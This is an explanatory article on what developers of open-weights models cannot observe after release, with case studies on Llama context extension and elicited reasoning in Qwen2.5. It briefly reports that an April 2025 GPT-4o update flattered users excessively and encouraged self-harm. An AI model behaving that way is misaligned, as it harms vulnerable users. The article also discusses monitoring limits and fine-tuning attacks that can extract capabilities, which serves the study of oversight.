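# What developers of open-weights models cannot see after release

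## What a developer can and cannot observe once weights are public

An open-weights model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Some developers also publish the training data and code, though many don't, and the term covers both. An introduction to the subject from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, explains that the parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns during training and uses to turn an input into an output. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights.

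A closed model's weights stay on servers the developer controls. Users send requests to those servers through a website or an API (an interface that lets one program call another over the internet), so the developer can see what people asked the model to do and how it responded. A developer that has published its weights can see neither the requests nor the responses for the copies people download. Users may have found that the model can do much more than the developer has heard about, and that difference is the visibility gap.

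### From download to answer

Downloading a model means copying a set of very large files. *Beyond Release*, a 2025 paper by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues on what it takes to use a released model, puts Llama 3.1 405B at 405 gigabytes of memory if each weight takes up one byte, and at least 810 gigabytes at its original precision. The user loads the files into the memory of one or more graphics processors and starts an inference program, the software that does the arithmetic. The program splits the prompt into tokens (short pieces of text), turns them into numbers, runs those numbers through the weights, and gets a probability for each token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

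The model runs on the user's machine and still works if the user disconnects from the network after downloading it. The weights are numbers in a file, so they cannot send information to the developer. An inference program could report usage statistics, but they would go to whoever wrote the program, and a user who objects can choose another.

For some users, the whole appeal of open weights is that the developer cannot see how they use the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists among the benefits of open weights that people can run a model where there is no reliable internet or where sensitive data must not leave the premises. If a hospital runs a model on its own computers to keep patient records from the developer, the developer also cannot see what the model did with those records.

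### Where the logs are

Whoever runs a model on a server can keep a usage log, which is a record of prompts and outputs. For a closed model, that is the developer or a partner working on the developer's terms. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's AI testing body, says companies that deploy closed models "fully control the points of access". They can check who their customers are, limit how many requests an account makes, and shut the account down.

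An open-weights model can run in three kinds of place, and the log sits somewhere different in each.

A developer that also offers its open model as a hosted service has logs for that service, just as the developer of a closed model would. How much use these logs cover varies widely between companies. When Solaiman and colleagues compared leading models in early 2025, DeepSeek sold API access to its v3 model, while API access to Llama 3.1 came only from third parties. DeepSeek could therefore see what programmers were building on its API, but Meta could learn directly only from its chat interface and depended on others for the rest. Even a busy hosted service presumably gives a skewed sample, since people with the most to hide have the most reason to use the model elsewhere.

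Hosting providers are companies other than the developer that run an open-weights model on their own servers and sell access to it. A provider may have logs, but the developer sees them only if the provider agrees to share them, and customers may well have chosen that provider on the understanding that it would not share them.

The user may also run the model on private hardware, in which case no outsider has a log, and there may be no log at all. Solaiman and colleagues call locally hosted models "less monitorable or not monitorable". Renting processors from a cloud company is nearly the same. The company knows how many machines the customer rented and for how long, but the customer runs the software, and any record of prompts ordinarily belongs to the customer.

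How much each of these matters depends on the model's size. According to the same paper, running Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $200,000 excluding the server, whereas a small model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek's R1, could run on a personal computer. Few individuals will run the largest models at home, so companies that could keep a log probably handle a larger share of the use of those models than of models that fit on a laptop.

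### What still reaches the developer

What remains is whatever people choose to make public. The main channels are these:

- Public posts, on forums, social media and code-sharing sites, can show a new trick within days of its discovery, usually with thin evidence.
- Papers describe a method and measure its effect, after the months that research and writing take.
- Derivatives, which are models that people make from released weights by fine-tuning, merging, compression or other alteration, show what somebody thought worth building, when the maker uploads the result to a site such as Hugging Face, the largest public repository of models.
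- Leaderboards, public rankings by test score, show how a model or a derivative performs on tests that someone has already written.
- Reports by third parties such as security firms, journalists and government institutes can bring out uses that the users themselves would never have announced.

Only the last of these helps much with people who want to stay unseen. Writing about oversight in general, CSET says that once the developer cannot monitor use, the burden of transparency falls on downstream users, and malicious users will not take it on. Users can also keep quiet for ordinary commercial reasons, as when a firm gets an unexpectedly good result from a free model.

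Hugging Face publishes download counts, but they don't reliably show how widely a model is used. One download can serve a single student or a company with a million customers, and the counts omit copies that users share directly with each other.

Tse and colleagues also suggest some indirect signals. A developer can watch how people abuse comparable closed models, assuming that users of downloaded copies attempt much the same things. It can also examine derivatives on public sites and join schemes through which companies warn one another of incidents. Watching closed models relies on someone else's logs and has the same limits as those logs. It also doesn't help with anything people can do to downloaded weights but not to a closed model.

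Developers may also be able to trace their models by technical means. Researchers have built watermarks into models so that copies can be recognised later, and have developed tests that infer from the weights of two models whether one descends from the other. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers from universities, government institutes and Hugging Face, finds that both methods are some way from practical use. Common alterations, including compression and fine-tuning, can make current watermarks undetectable, and charting the ancestry of every model on a platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons. The survey also covers the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models from 2025, one per organisation, and finds no mention of tracing methods used for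 safety, though it notes that such methods may have been used without being mentioned. Tracing also requires something to examine, either a published derivative or a piece of generated text. It can tell a developer that a model descends from its own, but not what the people running that model have found it can do.

Two intervals describe how slowly information about a released model emerges. The discovery lag is the time from the release of the weights to the first public record of a capability. The reporting lag is the time from the first public record of a discovery or use to the developer's first known awareness of it. Both depend on a public record. If someone found a capability in the first week and told nobody, and someone else posted it a year after release, the discovery lag would be a year.

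### Discoveries by prompting and discoveries by alteration

Suppose a user finds that a chat model translates a rare dialect well if the prompt opens with a page of grammar. Anyone who has the log of that conversation can see the discovery, because the log contains both the prompt and the translation. Users can make this kind of discovery just as well with a closed model as with an open one.

Suppose the user fine-tunes the model instead, which means training the finished model further on new data and so changing its weights. The data might be a few thousand translated sentences, and the model then translates well. A log of prompts from the altered model would contain an ordinary request and a good answer, but no record of the training that produced it. Nor would a prompt log show that someone had rewritten the inference code, steered the model by adjusting its internal activity while it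 runs, or merged it with another model by averaging their weights.

Users of a closed model mostly cannot do these things. The exception is fine-tuning, which some developers sell as a service; Solaiman and colleagues list both GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as models that customers could fine-tune. But then the customer hands the training data to the company that does the training, which ends up with a fuller record than a prompt log. (It can still be fooled. Casper and colleagues mention the reliable detection of disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem.)

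A developer with closed weights would have seen only some of what a developer with open weights missed. It would have seen most of the discoveries made by prompting, if someone read the logs. Most discoveries made by altering the weights would not have happened, because outsiders would not have had the weights. Those capabilities would have stayed unknown to everyone unless the developer's own staff looked for them.

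A capability of this sort is latent, meaning that the weights can produce it under some treatment but nobody has yet shown that they can. Once somebody does, it is demonstrated. Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's capabilities, and it includes better prompts, tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, extra computation and fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues use "capability overhangs" for cases where a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason in repeated steps, raises its performance well above what its developer advertised. They consider these overhangs poorly understood for open-weights models. They also point out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Those figures will not hold for the very largest models, but where they do, a great many people can try fine-tuning.

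Strictly speaking, latent capabilities lie outside the visibility gap, which covers what some user knows and the developer doesn't. Nobody has discovered a latent capability yet, so even perfect logs of every downloaded copy would not reveal it. The only way to find one is to try to elicit it. One success proves that the capability exists, but no number of failures rules it out, because a better method might have worked.

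This affects how far a developer can rely on its own tests. Tse and colleagues argue that tests of a model as released give only a lower bound on its worst-case behaviour, and that evaluators should judge an open-weights model by what a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning. That seems right. Simulated tampering, which means deliberately altering the weights and then testing the result, gives a better lower bound. Tse and colleagues say it gives a tighter upper bound, but that seems too generous. The outsider may have better data or more patience than the evaluator, and as Casper and colleagues observe, even a standard fine-tuning attack has too many settings for anyone to try them all.

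### What developers and researchers say about the gap

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI-safety organisation, wrote its framework with Z.AI, the company that develops the GLM series of open-weights models. In it, Tse and colleagues state that once a model has been downloaded, the developer has no central point from which to observe how people use, adapt or redistribute it. They list loss of visibility first among the misuse risks of open release. They recommend indirect signals that may reveal whole classes of misuse but "do not close the visibility gap". Casper and colleagues, writing as researchers, agree that open-weights models "generally cannot be centrally monitored", which makes it hard to study their risks or weigh their drawbacks against their benefits.

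Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2026, does not say outright that the company cannot monitor released weights. Meta promises to watch for malicious cyber use "across our products", which hardly covers a copy of Llama on someone else's server. The framework accepts that keeping it up to date requires observing models where people use them, but does not explain how Meta would do this for an open release. It also names "more advanced methods for performing post-deployment monitoring" as one of three areas for further research. Tse and colleagues cite the document as evidence that developers acknowledge the gap. The inference is fair, but the line about research refers to models in general.

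The document is more specific about what happens before release. If Meta is considering publishing a model's weights, it commits to training the model further in the risky domains to try to find the upper limit of its capabilities. Meta also counts on the wider community, which can inspect an open model and assess its capabilities independently. Both are sensible substitutes for monitoring a model after release, although the second works only when the community reports its findings to Meta.

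### Having logs and knowing what is in them

Even a company with complete logs may not know what its model can do. If a service handles ten million conversations a day, and a person can read one a minute for eight hours, reading them all would take more than 20,000 people. Companies use automated filters instead, but these find what somebody thought to look for, so they detect known forms of abuse far more readily than capabilities nobody expected. Solaiman and colleagues note that overseeing a heavily used service can be expensive, and that a company may fail to keep up with the traffic.

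A log also records only the conversation. It may show a request to repair forty lines of code and the repaired lines, but not whether the code worked or what it was for. Tse and colleagues, who otherwise stress the advantages of central control, concede that closed providers have only a narrow view of what people do with their models. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, drew on three workshops and a literature review to compile a report on gaps and open questions in the monitoring of deployed AI systems. It recorded repeated calls for guidance on how to monitor them.

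A developer that can log a model's use may still learn of a fault from outsiders. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI ran the service and could keep logs, but Casper and colleagues report that external evaluation after the release identified the problem. OpenAI then restored the previous version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released as downloadable weights later that year, outsiders could have found it in much the same way, but OpenAI could not have withdrawn the copies people already had.

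## Longer context for Llama, found by hobbyists in 2023

The first Llama models, which Meta described in a February 2023 paper, could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, or roughly 1,500 English words. This limit, called the context window, covers both the prompt and the answer. The models broke down when text exceeded it. *How Long Can Open-Source LLMs Truly Promise on Context Length?* (2023), a blog post by LMSYS Org, a group that builds and evaluates chatbots, reports that unmodified Llama models found items in a text perfectly when it was under 2,000 tokens long and almost never when it was longer.

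In June 2023 a pseudonymous developer, kaiokendev, showed that a one-line code change and a little fine-tuning could extend Llama's context window to 8,000 tokens. At nearly the same time, *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reported the same idea from Meta. Within days another pseudonymous developer, bloc97, posted a variant on Reddit that needed no training. The hobbyists shared all of their work in public posts, and Meta learned of it very quickly.

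### How Llama represents word order

When a language model processes a token, it computes how much weight to give each earlier token, a step called attention. The model computes a list of numbers called a query for the current token and a list called a key for each earlier one. It multiplies the query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the results to get that key's attention score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.

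The score by itself takes no account of where the tokens stand. Llama adds that information through rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which Jianlin Su and colleagues devised in 2021. In the Llama model with 7 billion parameters, each query and key has 128 numbers. RoPE groups them into 64 pairs and treats each pair as a point on a flat plane. For a token at position $m$, it rotates pair number $j$ around the origin by the angle

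$$m\,\theta_j, \qquad \theta_j = 10000^{-2j/d},$$

where $d$ is 128 and $j$ runs from 0 to 63. Pair 0 turns by one radian, about 57 degrees, for every token, so it comes full circle about every six tokens. Pair 63 needs about 54,400 tokens for one full turn.

Once RoPE has rotated a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$, their score depends only on the distance between them:

$$a(m-n) = \mathrm{Re}\sum_{j=0}^{d/2-1} h_j\, e^{i(m-n)\theta_j}.$$

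Here $h_j$ is a complex number computed from the $j$-th pairs of the unrotated query and key. The score is therefore a sum of 64 waves of different frequencies, each evaluated at the distance between the two tokens.

### Why unfamiliar positions break attention

Llama was trained only on distances below 2,048 tokens. Training shaped the queries and keys so that the waves add up to sensible scores within that range, but did not limit their sum outside it. Chen and colleagues illustrated the danger by fitting a curve made of the same waves to random points. The curve stayed between about −1 and 1 inside the range but could go beyond 8,000 outside it. Softmax takes the exponential of each score, so a score that large would pull nearly all the attention away from every other token.

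This also helps with an odd failure that Chen and colleagues observed. A model asked a question at position 3,000 fails even if the evidence is at position 2,900, only 100 tokens away, which is a familiar distance from training. Softmax compares the evidence with all the other tokens, and the wild scores from further back presumably outweigh it.

*YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) adds a second reason. Some pairs turn so slowly that they never complete a circle within the original window. By the formula, this is true of 23 of the 64 pairs in Llama 7B. In these pairs, each distance from the first token has its own angle, which the model can learn to treat as an absolute position. The slowest pair turns by at most 14 degrees over 2,048 tokens. By position 6,000 it has turned 40 degrees, an angle that never occurred in training.

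Neither account quite explains one of kaiokendev's experiments. Kaiokendev limited attention to the most recent tokens, so that no long distances remained, but the model still lost coherence at the usual limit. The test was informal and the code may have had a mistake, but theory clearly lagged behind practice at this point.

### Dividing the positions

Fine-tuning the model on longer texts, the obvious remedy, works poorly. Kaiokendev tried it without success, and Chen and colleagues later found that after more than 10,000 training steps, the model's usable window had grown only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

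Kaiokendev then tried restarting the position count whenever it reached 2,048. Without any training, a Llama model with 13 billion parameters stayed coherent well past 3,000 tokens, although the text turned to gibberish around each restart. Giving the same position to several neighbouring tokens worked better. The final version multiplied every position by a quarter, which took one line of code, and kaiokendev fine-tuned models with this change. Kaiokendev chose a quarter for no deeper reason than that OpenAI kept raising its context windows by a factor of four.

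Chen and colleagues call the method Position Interpolation. If $L$ is the original window and $L'$ the new one, a token at position $m$ gets the rotation for position $mL/L'$. This is the same as dividing $m$ by $s = L'/L$.

Suppose the new window is 8,192 tokens, so that $s$ is 4. The token at position 6,000 gets the rotation for position 1,500, which is well inside the original range, and the token at 6,001 gets the rotation for 1,500.25. Training never used fractional positions, but the formula accepts them, and the waves are smooth between whole numbers. The slowest pair now turns by 10 degrees at position 6,000 instead of 40. However, the fastest pair now turns by only 14 degrees from one token to the next instead of 57, so the model has to distinguish neighbouring tokens by smaller differences. Brief fine-tuning helps it adjust.

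Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a score at a fractional position can be from the straight line between the scores at the whole numbers on either side. That limit is about 600 times smaller than the one Su's formula gives for scores at any distance. Both limits are guaranteed maximums, so the actual values might differ by much more or much less.

Their experiments are better evidence. They measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts the next token in a text. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. On a collection of books, Llama 7B scored 7.20 at 2,048 tokens and over 1,000 at 8,192. Dividing the positions by four reduced the perplexity at 8,192 tokens to 16.1 before any training. It fell to 7.12 after 200 steps of fine-tuning and 6.95 after 1,000. A version extended to 32,768 tokens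 reached 6.77. On mathematical papers, that version's perplexity rose from 2.24 at 16,384 tokens to 2.48 at 32,768.

They also hid a five-digit number in a long stretch of filler text and asked the models to repeat it. After 200 training steps, the extended models could do this across their whole new window. The standard was lenient, since a 20 percent success rate at each distance counted as a pass.

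Stretching the window somewhat reduced performance on short tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama 7B's score fell from 76.1 percent to 73.2 when the window was stretched to 8,192 tokens, and to 64.7 at 32,768. Chen and colleagues describe the loss at 8,192 as "up to 2%", but on BoolQ it was 2.9 points. Fine-tuning on a different set of texts reduced the BoolQ loss to 0.6 points.

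LMSYS Org published an independent use of the method on 29 June. It divided token positions by eight, fine-tuned two Llama models on conversations of up to 16,000 tokens, and put the cost at about $300 for the smaller model and $700 for the larger. The larger model named the first topic of a long conversation about as reliably as OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, but it became less accurate at finding a single line of text as the length neared 16,000 tokens. MPT-7B-storywriter, whose developer claimed a window of 84,000 tokens, scored barely 50 percent on the easier topic task at 16,000.

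### Changing the base instead

Bloc97 objected that Position Interpolation slows the rotation of all 64 pairs equally. The slow pairs need this, because they would otherwise reach angles that did not occur in training. The fast pairs go through the full circle many times in training, and slowing them only makes it harder to tell which of two nearby tokens comes first.

Bloc97 left the positions alone and changed the number 10,000 in the formula for $\theta_j$, which is called the base. For a base $b$ and a stretch of $s$, the new base is

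$$b' = b\, s^{d/(d-2)}.$$

For Llama 7B and a stretch of 4, this comes to about 40,900. Pair 0 doesn't change at all, because its exponent is zero and any base to the power of zero is 1. The exponent $d/(d-2)$ makes the slowest pair exactly four times slower, as in Position Interpolation. The pairs in between slow down by degrees. The formulas give the following numbers of tokens for one full turn:

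| Pair | Original | Position Interpolation | Changed base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 6.3 | 25 | 6.3 |
| 32 | 628 | 2,513 | 1,271 |
| 63 (slowest) | 54,400 | 217,600 | 217,600 |

Bloc97 called this "NTK-aware" scaling, after the neural tangent kernel, a theory used to explain why networks struggle to learn fine detail from inputs that vary too slowly. Bloc97 said it took a lunch break to derive the formula. The evidence in the post was a graph of average perplexity over 40 long prompts. Bloc97 did not have the resources to test fine-tuning.

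Peng and colleagues later tested Llama 7B on mathematical texts without any fine-tuning, and their results supported the claim. The original model had a perplexity of 4.05 at 2,048 tokens (lower is better). At 8,192 tokens, dividing positions by four gave 6.18. Changing the base for a fourfold extension failed at that length, with a perplexity above 10, but setting it for an eightfold extension gave 4.24. Bloc97 had also used a setting of 8 to get a fourfold extension. Users had to set the base for a longer context than they needed, and finding the best setting usually took some trial and error.

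The change bloc97 made is in the inference program and leaves Meta's weights untouched, so the ability to use longer texts was latent in Llama from the start. Chen and colleagues found that even with Position Interpolation, the choice of fine-tuning texts made little difference. They suggest that the model was adapting to new positions rather than acquiring new knowledge.

A third Reddit user, emozilla, soon posted a refinement called "Dynamic NTK", which applies no stretch until the text exceeds the original window, then increases it as the text grows. Alibaba used it in Qwen 7B, another open-weights model from 2023.

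### From Reddit to YaRN

The contact addresses on the *YaRN* paper begin with "bloc" and "emozilla", so at least two of the hobbyists had turned their posts into research. The paper was out by 31 August 2023, when cebtenzzre (2023) told other developers about it in *llama*, a discussion of adding the new method to llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers.

YaRN replaces bloc97's gradual slowing with an explicit rule. For each pair, Peng and colleagues count the full turns $r$ that it makes within the original window. If $r$ is below 1, they slow the pair by the full factor $s$. If $r$ is above 32, they leave it alone. In between they blend the two:

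$$\theta_j' = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{\theta_j}{s} + \gamma\,\theta_j,$$

where $\gamma$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 as $r$ goes from 1 to 32. In Llama 7B this leaves the 17 fastest pairs untouched, slows the 23 slowest fully and blends the other 24. The limits of 1 and 32 came from experiments on Llama models, and other models may need different ones.

YaRN also multiplies all queries and keys by $0.1\ln(s)+1$, which is about 1.14 when the context is stretched to four times its length. This widens the differences between attention scores, so the model concentrates more on the highest-scoring tokens. Peng and colleagues got the formula by fitting a curve to measurements and don't offer a theoretical reason for it.

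"YaRN: Efficient Context Window Extension of Large Language Models" compared four methods by fine-tuning Llama 7B with each for 400 steps, for a window of 32,768 tokens. At the full length, YaRN had a perplexity of 2.77 (lower is better), the blending rule on its own 2.81, Position Interpolation 3.57 and the changed base 8.49. The paper also extended the window of Llama 2 7B from 4,096 tokens to 131,072. The extended model found a hidden number 99.4 percent of the time, even though no training text was longer than about 64,000 tokens.

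Extending Llama 7B to 32,768 tokens took 128 hours of computing time, summed across machines, on the A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At the $3 an hour that LMSYS Org assumed, that comes to about $400. Peng and colleagues put Chen's extension of the same model to 16,384 tokens at 640 hours, or about $1,900. Extending Llama 2 7B to 131,072 tokens took 384 hours, or about $1,150. Small firms and some individuals could afford any of these.

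Peng and colleagues conclude that YaRN can replace Position Interpolation "with no downsides", but their results don't fully support this. With YaRN, Llama 7B fell from 35.7 percent to 30.0 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. With Position Interpolation it scored 25.9, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four choices. The blending rule without the extra multiplication scored 32.7. Llama 2 7B lost only about two points when its context was extended to 131,072 tokens.

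Researchers initially disagreed about which method was best. *Giraffe* (August 2023) compares such methods on Llama and Llama 2 and ranks plain division of positions first. It also treats perplexity as too coarse a measure for long texts and adds question-answering and retrieval tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Some forum claims were also too strong. cebtenzzre told other developers that bloc97's first method "does not converge when fine-tuning". But in the comparison by Peng and colleagues, it fine-tuned well up to 16,384 tokens, where it scored 3.21 against Position Interpolation's 3.97 (lower is better), and failed only at longer contexts.

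### The method in later models

Later models also use rescaled rotary embedding, which people invented for earlier ones. The configuration file for OpenAI's 2025 gpt-oss models specifies YaRN, which stretches the context by a factor of 32, from 4,096 tokens to 131,072, with the same limits of 1 and 32 turns. Meta's Llama 3 family uses a base of 500,000 and a scheme similar to YaRN's blending rule.

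Forgather's *H.P. Lovecraft long-context experiments*, a tutorial for a model-training program, show why a developer might prefer a larger base. The experiments fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on texts of 8,000 tokens under four settings and measured perplexity on a story the model had not trained on. YaRN, set for 8,000 tokens, had the second-lowest perplexity at 4,000 tokens, behind the unmodified model, and the lowest at 8,000 (20.7), but its perplexity rose to 492 at 16,000. The Llama 3 settings had a higher perplexity at 8,000 (24.5), but it rose only to 27.8 at 16,000. These results are only an illustration, since they come from one story and one small model.

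Getting models to handle longer texts is still an open problem. Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* argues that positional embeddings such as RoPE help a model learn during training but then become the main obstacle to longer texts. Its method, DroPE, removes them after training.

### How quickly Meta found out

The discovery took about four months, from the Llama paper in February 2023 to kaiokendev's posts in June. No technical obstacle prevented an earlier discovery, because RoPE had been public since 2021 and the change took one line of code. But people first had to want longer texts, fail with the obvious methods, and then think of squeezing the positions.

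The reporting lag was far shorter. Kaiokendev's write-up has notes dated 23 June, and the trick was already getting attention when the write-up appeared. By 27 June kaiokendev had added a link to the paper by Chen and colleagues at Meta, which cites the write-up. They write, "Right before our release, we are informed with a concurrent blogpost". They also link to a Reddit thread and a GitHub discussion, and note that hobbyists were getting good results with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Going by the dated notes, Meta's researchers knew within days, though the lag could be a little longer if the first public post came well before 23 June.

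Meta learned less from outsiders than those dates suggest. Chen and colleagues had already run their own experiments on models of up to 65 billion parameters, so the company knew that Llama could handle longer texts before it knew that outsiders had found this too. It did learn that outsiders could do it with far less computing power. Both sides describe the discoveries as independent, and EleutherAI, a research group that later explained the method, credits both.

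Peng and colleagues point out that Meta's Code Llama, released shortly before their paper, makes the same change as bloc97's variant, with a base of one million. Meta called it "adjusted base frequency". Meta was using the method within about two months of bloc97's post, but the different name leaves open whether its researchers had read the post or worked out the method themselves.

### Would usage logs have helped?

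If Meta had kept Llama on its own servers, it would have seen plenty of requests in its logs that ran into the context limit, but not the solution, because outsiders could not have changed how the model rotates its queries and keys. Hobbyists found the solution by altering the model, although bloc97 changed the program that runs it rather than the weights.

A log from a modified copy would have been more useful. If a hosting provider had applied bloc97's change, its logs would have shown sensible answers to 6,000-token prompts. Anyone who knew about the 2,048-token limit could have seen that something had changed, but not what. To learn about this ability sooner, Meta would have had to run the experiment sooner, and its own researchers discovered it at about the same time as the hobbyists.

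The news spread quickly because anyone could check it. A reader of bloc97's post could copy three lines of code into a notebook, paste in a long document and see within hours whether the model made sense of it. There was an obvious number to measure, and the unmodified model failed so completely that even a rough test would show the difference. Developers of llama.cpp soon added settings for both methods, so users could try them without editing any code. A discovery that depends on a long run of further training, like the reasoning ability that outside researchers later drew out of Qwen2.5, is harder to confirm quickly.

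The people involved also had good reasons to share their findings. Thousands of hobbyists wanted longer conversations and stories, they gathered on a public forum, and those who made discoveries gained recognition by posting them, even under pseudonyms. Meta soon knew that people could give Llama 8,000 tokens of input, but it could learn very little from the posts about what that input contained.

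## Reasoning ability drawn out of Qwen2.5 by outside researchers

Qwen2.5 is a family of open-weights language models from Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. One branch, Qwen2.5-Math, specialises in mathematics. Alibaba published its report on that branch in September 2024. Over the next ten months, outside researchers found that, after very little added training, the models could do much harder mathematics than their initial scores suggested. In one experiment, the training rewarded the model at random.

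Readers could check the forum posts about Llama's longer context window within hours, but the Qwen2.5 results came out in papers, and researchers still disagree about what they mean. The models may have had the reasoning ability all along without showing it, learned it from the added training, or partly memorised the test questions.

### A thousand worked examples

A reasoning model writes out its working at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the approach famous in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched o1 in January 2025 through very large-scale reinforcement learning. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get similar results. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions.

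The researchers collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini write its reasoning and an answer for each. They removed faulty questions and those Qwen2.5 could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 fields, favouring those with long reasoning. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors.

The researchers also forced the model to think for longer. A reasoning model produces a special marker when it has finished its working. Their program suppressed the marker and added the word "Wait", so the model carried on. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it recounted and found three.

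Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same model on only 817 problems, which they had filtered from tens of millions. The solutions came from human experts and from models such as DeepSeek R1, and the researchers went through them to find out what made a good one. Both groups tested their models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American competition for strong high-school students, and on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The scores are percentages:

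| Study | Test | Before training | After training | With "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 |
| s1 | MATH-500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 |
| LIMO | AIME 2024 | 16.5 | 57.1 | not used |
| LIMO | MATH-500 | 79.4 | 94.8 | not used |

Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 points, so s1 went from 8 correct answers to 15, and forcing longer answers added two more. The unaltered model also scored ten points lower in one study than in the other. Muennighoff and colleagues took one answer per problem, with the model always choosing the most likely token, while Ye and colleagues averaged over 16 answers generated with some randomness. This difference in testing method may explain much of the gap between the starting scores.

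The LIMO paper also highlights an average gain of 40.5 points across ten tests. That gain is measured against a copy of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on 100,000 examples from another collection, which made the model worse. Compared with the unaltered model, the average gain is 22.9 points, which is still large.

Both groups believe that the ability was already in the weights. Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that the model saw a great deal of reasoning during its original training and that the 1,000 examples "just" activated it. Two of their results fit this well. Training on all 59,000 examples produced an AIME score of 53.3 percent, only slightly above the 50.0 percent from training on 1,000. The researchers also graded only 53.6 percent of the 1,000 solutions as correct. If the examples had been teaching the model mathematics, the wrong solutions should have mattered more.

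Ye and colleagues provide better evidence by fine-tuning Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older Alibaba model with the same architecture and number of parameters, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0 percent on AIME 2024 and 60.4 percent on MATH-500. The examples alone were not enough, and the obvious difference between the models is that Alibaba had trained Qwen2.5 on more and better mathematical text.

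*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), a later work from the s1 project, omits the earlier qualification and treats the result as showing that the ability is latent in pretrained weights. This is a little too strong, because the examples came largely from stronger reasoning models and may have taught Qwen2.5 to check its work and start again after a mistake, even if they taught it no new mathematics.

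### Training with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with checkable answers avoids this complication, because the model never sees anyone else's solutions. The version that most of these studies used, called GRPO, works as follows:

1. The training program gives the model a problem whose answer it knows, and the model writes several solutions, say eight, with some randomness so that they differ.
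2. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It ignores the working.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (The program usually rescales these numbers.)
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens in solutions with a positive number become more probable and those in solutions with a negative number less probable.
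5. It moves on to more problems and repeats the process, often for hundreds of rounds.

The model learns only from solutions it wrote. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so this step does not change the model.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, replaced the checker with progressively worse ones. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500, and got these results:

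| What earned a reward | Gain in points | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 | 76.5 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 73.5 |
| Chance (a 50 percent probability for any answer) | 21.4 | 70.8 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 | 63.2 |

Rewarding the model's answers by coin toss produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. The same training did little for models outside the Qwen family. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse when rewarded at random or for wrong answers.

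The gains also shrank on new problems. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems were written after the models' training data ended, correct marking did clearly better than the other rewards, which changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Part of the explanation is what Shao and colleagues call code reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes a short Python program in the middle of a solution and predicts its output, although it cannot run the program. Before training, it did this in 65 percent of its MATH-500 answers. Those answers were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for the others. After training with any of the bad rewards, it used code reasoning in about 90 percent or more of its answers.

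The habit can't explain the whole gain, though. If both success rates had stayed the same, its rise from 65 to 90 percent would have lifted the overall score to about 58 percent. Even a rise to 100 percent would have lifted the score only to 60.9, but training with random rewards raised it to 70.8.

It is also odd that rewards decided by coin toss push the model in any particular direction. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set amount, often 20 percent, from its value before the update, GRPO ignores rewards that would push it further in the same direction but still counts those that would push it back.

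A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. It can reach both, so the effects roughly cancel. A token with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Because no probability can exceed 1, only the lower limit takes effect. Over many coin tosses, tokens that were already likely become more likely, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

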